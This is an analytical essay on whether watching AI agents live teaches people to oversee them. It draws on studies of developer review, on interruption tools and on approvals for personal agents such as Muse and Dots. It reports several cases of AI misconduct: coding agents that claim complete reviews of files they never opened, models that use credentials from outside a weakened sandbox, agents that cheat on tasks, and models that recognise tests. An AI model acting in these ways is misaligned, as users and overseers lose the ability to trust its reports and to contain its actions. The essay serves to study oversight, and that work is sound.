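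*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence of misleading reports. It tested agents on work that required them to read particular files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent misleadingly claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in these misleading runs than in runs where they opened every file.

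A simple program could detect this kind of failure from the log by comparing the files the agent opened with the files it was supposed to read, so the engineer would not have to notice it herself. The program would not detect that the agent had misunderstood a file it opened.

People catch other false claims only by questioning them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected real conversations in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported. In one, the agent had reported fixing how a program set up its database, but the code it wrote discarded every instruction meant for the database. This method misses the false claims that users didn't suspect, which are the bigger problem after a night of unwatched runs.

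A short report can be good if it contains what the reader needs, so *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares the instructions that follow from a report alone with those that follow from the report plus the missing facts. This is a better test than counting omitted actions, because the engineer needs to know that the agent never ran the tests but not about every file search.

### How developers review in practice

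For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers described four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they used settings and standing instructions to limit what it could do (a priori control). They also agreed on an approach with the agent and divided the work into small pieces (co-planning). They rarely watched the agent as it worked (real-time monitoring). The form they discussed most was checking the finished work (post hoc review).

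A priori control may be the easiest way to carry a lesson from live watching into background execution. The developers based their limits on failures they had seen or could imagine. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. If the engineer sees her agent mishandle time zones, she can add an instruction about them right away. The instruction will still be there in a month, even if she has forgotten the lesson by then, as drivers forgot the limits of their cruise control. But agents don't always follow instructions, and she can only write rules about problems she has thought of.

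When the developers reviewed finished work, they relied on shortcuts. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are quicker to read than code. This kind of review would have missed the silent faults in the Python experiment. Developers also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, although agents often abandon parts of their plans. They skimmed code and summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and released it because the lines "looked legit".

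Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary because there is more code than anyone can fully check. Some developers were much stricter when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews don't show how many faults either approach let through.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents said they review an agent's changes manually, 67.0% said they check its reasoning, logs or other records of the run, and 39.1% said they use another tool or agent to check the work. Most respondents (62.6%) had doubts about actions that agents claimed to be taking. These answers suggest that many developers know not to rely on the agent's report alone, but they don't show how often developers check beyond it.

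People who open a trace rarely read all of it. Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) mostly used a trace display to answer specific questions about a run. This is a sensible way to read a long record if they ask the right questions. Someone who has watched an agent skip its tests might know to check the trace for whether the tests were run. If so, live watching could make later reviews more effective.

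Reviewers may also change over months of checking agents' work. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people, apparently the same reviewers whose approval rate rose in *Habituation at the Gate*. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

*Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers wrote fewer comments over time. The comments still averaged between 16 and 20 words throughout, and references to specific code and requests for changes showed no steady decline. Reviewers may therefore have commented less often but with as much care as before, which is some evidence that they weren't approving everything without reading it. However, comments can't show how carefully someone read a change they approved without commenting.

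### Drifting away from a live run

Watching a run and reviewing it afterwards may differ less in practice than they seem to. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study by researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, reports interviews with 12 people, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched an agent work so they could catch errors. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder.

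Watching the agent was tedious, and most interviewees struggled to make sense of its trace. One said, "I don't know what it's doing", and resorted to trusting the agent. Another often missed the end of a run, even while watching for it. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media. Some stayed away longer than they intended.

The engineer may therefore have spent much less of her five weeks watching the agent than she remembers. The worked example assumes that she noticed only one in three failures during live runs. If she was answering email for half of each run, that rate is not too low, and she would also have had fewer chances to learn where the agent fails.

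### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

Some of the problems in these studies came from the agent's assumptions rather than from mistakes in the usual sense. For example, an agent may assume a family lives outside Washington and calculate the price correctly for that assumption. Users can't specify everything in advance, so the agent has to make some choices for them, and it may not mention those choices afterwards.

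In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), researchers who used agents for long projects raised the problem of choices the agent makes without reporting them, which one researcher called "forks in the road". All the interviewees said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were useful, and less when they could not. One became reluctant to hand over long tasks after a hidden decision caused trouble. Another, whose agent sometimes listed its options with reasons, followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. Seeing the options may therefore make people more willing to delegate without making them much more likely to disagree.

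*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that appears after the run and shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. They considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and what helps capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from negative to positive.

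Each participant saw a single analysis for one question, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other question, they saw either three analyses or all nine. They stated their beliefs before and after, which allowed the researchers to calculate how much weight they gave to an extreme result:

Weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

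A person who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Participants who saw several analyses gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average, a standardised effect of −0.63. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results. Participants rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or statistical model to change.

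People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display than on a single analysis, and rated the material as more complex. If the engineer spent that much longer on each of her ten reports, she would need another 23 minutes every morning. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little benefit, although the study was too small to settle this.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues always chose an extreme result for the single analysis, and a typical one would have misled people less. Human experts designed the analyses, whereas an agent would have to find sensible alternatives itself and spend computing time on them. Every analysis was defensible, so the experiment was about differences between reasonable analyses, not errors. A map of alternatives would have helped with the aquarium price, but it would not have revealed the missing item in the pizza order.

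*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* introduces Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat for use during the run. It lists decisions the user did not ask for, suggests ideas to explore and answers questions without interrupting the agent. Sixteen people used an agent for two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web applications and half made short videos.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
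|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Felt involved in the agent's work (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people discovered while the agent was still working that it had made a decision they didn't want. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared.

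The median rating of mental demand doubled when participants used Sidecar. Some felt that new suggestions arrived before they had dealt with the last ones, and many looked at Sidecar instead of the code. Users could not always judge the decisions it listed. For example, a designer with no coding background saw notes about an algorithm but wanted to know about fonts and spacing. The study didn't measure whether the finished work was better, and five people said that novelty was part of the appeal.

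Sidecar might be most useful to the engineer during her first five weeks. Several participants realised from its lists what they had left out of their instructions. If she learned from the lists which decisions her agent tends to make for her, she could specify them before leaving it to work overnight. The sessions lasted an hour, so they can't show whether people remember such lessons.

Learning about an agent's choice the next morning is enough only if the user can still reverse it. Suppose the agent moves her customer records to a new database and decides to merge any that share an email address. If the report mentions the merge, she can separate the records of a married couple who share an email account, provided the agent hasn't deleted the originals.

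## Personal agents that work in the background

OpenAI and Meta now offer agents that run personal errands while the user is away. A programmer can usually undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, but someone whose agent pays the wrong bill or emails the wrong landlord has to ask another person to put it right. These agents are mainly relevant to two of the conditions for transfer: the agent and its tasks must resemble what the user watched, and the user must find a mistake in time to undo it. The companies' descriptions of their controls are not evidence of how well people use them.

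### From watch mode to always-on agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. On sensitive sites, such as email, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise it closely. This protected people where mistakes could be serious, and it also gave them practice at supervising the agent. However, the daydreaming pilots showed that being present doesn't guarantee learning.

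Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a more independent product that worked on its own computer. According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a user could ask it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, and it would prompt them to log in to websites. The prompt at least brought the user back when the agent reached a private account.

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in September 2026, require less involvement from the user. Muse can send emails and make payments through other apps, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that it can also phone customer service for the user. Each OpenAI agent, called a dot, keeps working between conversations. It can now sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots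 opens up*), which gives the user one less reason to be present.

Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve to get started" after a few days of testing. New users can hand over an errand on the first day, much as new Claude Code users now begin in auto mode. But starting an agent gives them no practice in judging its work, which is a different skill.

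Nobody outside the companies has used these agents for long. OpenAI first limited Dots to its more expensive plans, partly because the agents need a lot of computing power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that a limited release would also help the company and its users learn how people use the agents. When OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, the first users had had them for only about two months.

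### What users see, approve and can undo

When a user isn't working with their dot, it reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) explains that it does this with read-only tools, so it can read an email but not answer it. Reading is hard to undo in that the agent has seen the information, but it leaves the user's accounts unchanged.

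The dot often needs permission to change something. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Reynar recounts another example from OpenAI's launch announcement, in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication.

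| Errand | What the dot does first | What the user approves | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for the television | Finds the lower price and checks the policy | The refund request | The user can withdraw the request if the shop has not acted on it |
| Forgotten invoice | Notices the omission and prepares the invoice | Sending it | The user can send a correction, but the client has seen the first version |
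| Purchase through ChatGPT's Wallet feature | Prepares the purchase | Completing the purchase | The user can return the item if the seller allows it |

The last column is based on the errands themselves, not on an undo feature. In all three cases, asking first protects the user better than repairing the damage afterwards.

However, the user is approving the last step of a process they did not watch. A refund request can look reasonable even if the dot has misread the policy, and the user would have to open the policy to find out. Even then they might miss the problem, like the people in the Berlin experiments who opened the contradicting readings without taking them in.

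Muse seems to ask for approval at a different point. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes an agent that devises its own plan for a request and carries it out once authorised. Approving a plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding early, but it happens before anyone can know what the agent will encounter. This matters most for work that depends on other people's replies, such as negotiating, which *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) lists among Muse's jobs. For example, a user who approves "get a better price on my internet" hasn't necessarily approved a two-year contract.

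Both companies add an automated check, as Anthropic does in Claude's auto mode. Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, that looks for online actions the user has not approved. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before a dot acts, and "Custom Rules" that let users set their preferences. Like auto mode, these checks are less likely to catch an agent that stays within its permission but books the wrong weekend, because the user may be the only one who knows which weekend was right.

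People can also set permissions before they have any relevant experience. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers connected apps in general, explains that users can choose account-wide defaults before they connect a particular app. Someone could decide what ChatGPT may do in their calendar without having seen it use one. For its separate workspace agents, which businesses build for their staff, OpenAI requires human approval by default for actions that change something. The person who builds the agent can change this default, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, and might do so after studying a month of results or after seeing it work well for one afternoon.

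OpenAI's *Introducing dots* includes the heading "You're always in control." The company made the same promise about earlier agents, and the campaign group Privacy International examined it in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, warning that the firms and the data they collect could become targets for exploitation. For oversight, the promise is true in a limited sense, because a user can pause a dot at any time (Thesis9, *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?*, 2026). But pausing can't recall an email the dot has already sent, and a user has no reason to pause an agent whose mistake they haven't noticed.

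### A different agent from the one the user watched

A user who spends weeks watching an agent may end up relying on a different one if the model behind it is replaced. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra less than a day after OpenAI had delayed that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. With the successor so close to release, people who got to know a dot in its first weeks could expect its behaviour to change before long.

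A new version can behave very differently from the last. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 on tests in which Anthropic gave its models a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Someone watching fifty such scenarios would expect to see this about 20 times with the older model and once or twice with the newer one.

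Those rates do not apply to ordinary errands, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to give the models an opportunity. The change here was also for the better, so someone who had learned to distrust Mythos 5 would only have been too cautious with its successor. Still, a user can't tell from watching the old version whether the new one will be better, worse, or better in some respects and worse in others.

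Products differ even more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with results from 25 scenarios that tested whether agents cheat on their tasks. The cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Knowing the brand doesn't help much in choosing an agent, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

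The engineer could detect differences this large by watching live, provided the cheating was visible. If an agent cheated in 8% of independent runs, the chance of seeing no cheating in fifty runs would be 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. If it cheated in 0.8%, the chance would be about 67%. She could therefore learn a good deal about the agent she watched, but nothing about the one her phone company installs next year. She might well trust the new agent anyway because of her experience with the old one.

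Some models also show signs of recognising tests, so test results may not match their behaviour in normal use. These signs are not evidence that the models act differently when a user is watching.

A change of circumstances can matter as much as a change of model. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he won't give Muse or Dots access to his email, bank details or health records because he fears that someone could take advantage of the agents, or that they might "decide to go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but his first worry points to a limit on what watching can teach. If nobody tried to trick the agent during the fifty runs that a user watched, those runs contain no evidence about what it will do when a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions.

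### Between the prompt and the report

Even if the agent stays the same and nobody attacks it, the user might still hope that following its work shows where it is heading. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that receive a question and some facts about a user, research the question without further human input, and write a report with recommendations.

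The researchers varied one fact about the user at a time and kept everything else the same. In an invented example, two people ask how to invest their savings and differ only in that one can afford losses and the other needs the money next year. The agent researches the question separately for each, and the researchers compare its search requests, any working drafts and the final reports.

Language models judged whether each request or report suited the first person, the second, both or neither, without knowing which person the agent had been given. They read everything twice, with the two descriptions in opposite orders, and the researchers discarded judgements that disagreed. A report that suited only the first person scored 1, one that suited only the second scored −1, and one that suited both or neither scored 0. The separation between the two reports was then:

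(score of the first person's report − score of the second person's report) / 2

If the agent tells the first person to buy shares and the second to keep cash, the separation is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1. If both get the same advice, it is 0. For searches, the researchers first averaged the scores of all the requests in a run.

The main study used models from five developers on 24 tasks, with 110 pairs of users. Average separation was 0.15 for search requests and 0.83 for final reports. In an earlier exploratory analysis, agents working for different users looked into the same broad question in 363 of 390 comparisons, though they often divided their searches differently among the questions.

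The two averages exaggerate the contrast. Most research includes neutral requests, such as a search for a fund's fees, which pull the first average towards zero, while a report's score depends only on its main recommendations. Liu and colleagues warn that the two measures are not on the same scale, so the gap between 0.15 and 0.83 doesn't measure how much the influence of the user's details grew.

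A narrower result avoids much of this problem. Among the pairs whose requests showed no separation, the evaluators could classify both final reports in 28, and the reports differed in the expected direction in 27 of those. A person who followed the searches in those runs would have had little basis for predicting that the two users would get different advice.

This isn't necessarily a fault, since a good financial adviser might read the same documents for both clients and recommend different things. But it means that sensible searches are weak evidence of a suitable recommendation. The user needs to know how the agent got from the documents to the advice, which the list of searches doesn't show. Drafts may be more useful, because the general direction of a recommendation often stayed the same from draft to final report, even after heavy rewriting. A user with ten minutes to spare during a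 long run would probably do better to open a draft than to watch the searches.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether people can predict or correct an agent's recommendations. Language models made the judgements, and the evaluators could classify both reports in only about 63% of the pairs. Someone watching the work might notice clues that the scoring missed. But the study gives no reason to think that watching web pages open for an hour would teach a user how their dot weighs their interests.

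### Earned autonomy and the record it needs

Companies could reduce live watching only as an agent proves reliable. Under this approach, called earned autonomy, the agent starts under close supervision, and the people responsible for it later require fewer approvals. They can do this separately for each kind of action, for example by letting the agent move calendar entries on its own while still approving its payments. If the agent fails or its circumstances change, they restore the approvals.

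One argument for this is that approvals take attention and often bring little benefit. Suppose an approval takes half a minute and the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong. A user who caught every error would save time by approving actions if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. A user who caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, would save time only if a mistake would waste more than about six hours. Dropping approvals for small, reversible actions would waste less time and might leave people more attentive to the rest. It would also replace a vague feeling of readiness with a standard that someone else can inspect.

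The standard is only as good as the record behind it. An invented log for the engineer's personal agent shows what can go wrong:

| Kind of action | Version of the agent | Actions checked | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | Old | 400 | 4 (1%) |
| Answering routine emails | New | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Requesting refunds | Old | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Requesting refunds | New | 0 | Unknown |

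Overall, the agent failed in 10 of 500 actions, or 2%. If the engineer relaxed all approvals because of that figure, she would also let the new version request refunds without approval. The new version has never requested a refund under supervision, and the old version got refund requests wrong one time in ten. To justify letting the agent take an action on its own, she needs a record of that version taking that action in similar conditions.

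She also needs someone or something to check whether each action succeeded. She can't rely on the agent's own report, for the reasons found in the studies of coding agents, or on a list of her approvals, which would record her behaviour and not the agent's.

Her impressions are an even worse substitute. She remembers only the failures she noticed, and she probably doesn't know how many actions the agent took in total. A memorable success with a difficult airline may influence her more than thirty dull emails. She also doesn't keep separate tallies for each version of the agent, particularly if she doesn't know when the developer changed it.

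Even a good log may contain too few actions to show that an agent rarely fails. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a user would need to see 2,995 actions without a failure. At ten emails a week, that would take almost six years. A company with many customers could collect that many quickly, but its average failure rate might hide failures on the kind of email that only she sends. For rare and irreversible mistakes, such as emptying a bank account, it may be better never to relax approval because of a clean record alone.

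Developers could shorten the wait after an update by saving past tasks with known correct results, running the new version on them without letting it send or buy anything, and publishing the results for each kind of action. Gray Swan's tracker shows that outsiders can also compare models on the same scenarios, but a test of cheating doesn't measure whether an agent picks the right weekend for a trip.

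Somebody also has to keep checking the agent's actions after approvals end, or the record will stop growing when the user stops watching. If the agent takes 300 actions a month and the engineer checks a random 30 of them, a month without failures gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate. She would need ten such months to lower the bound to 1%, and if a new model were introduced in the seventh month, her earlier checks would cover only the old one.
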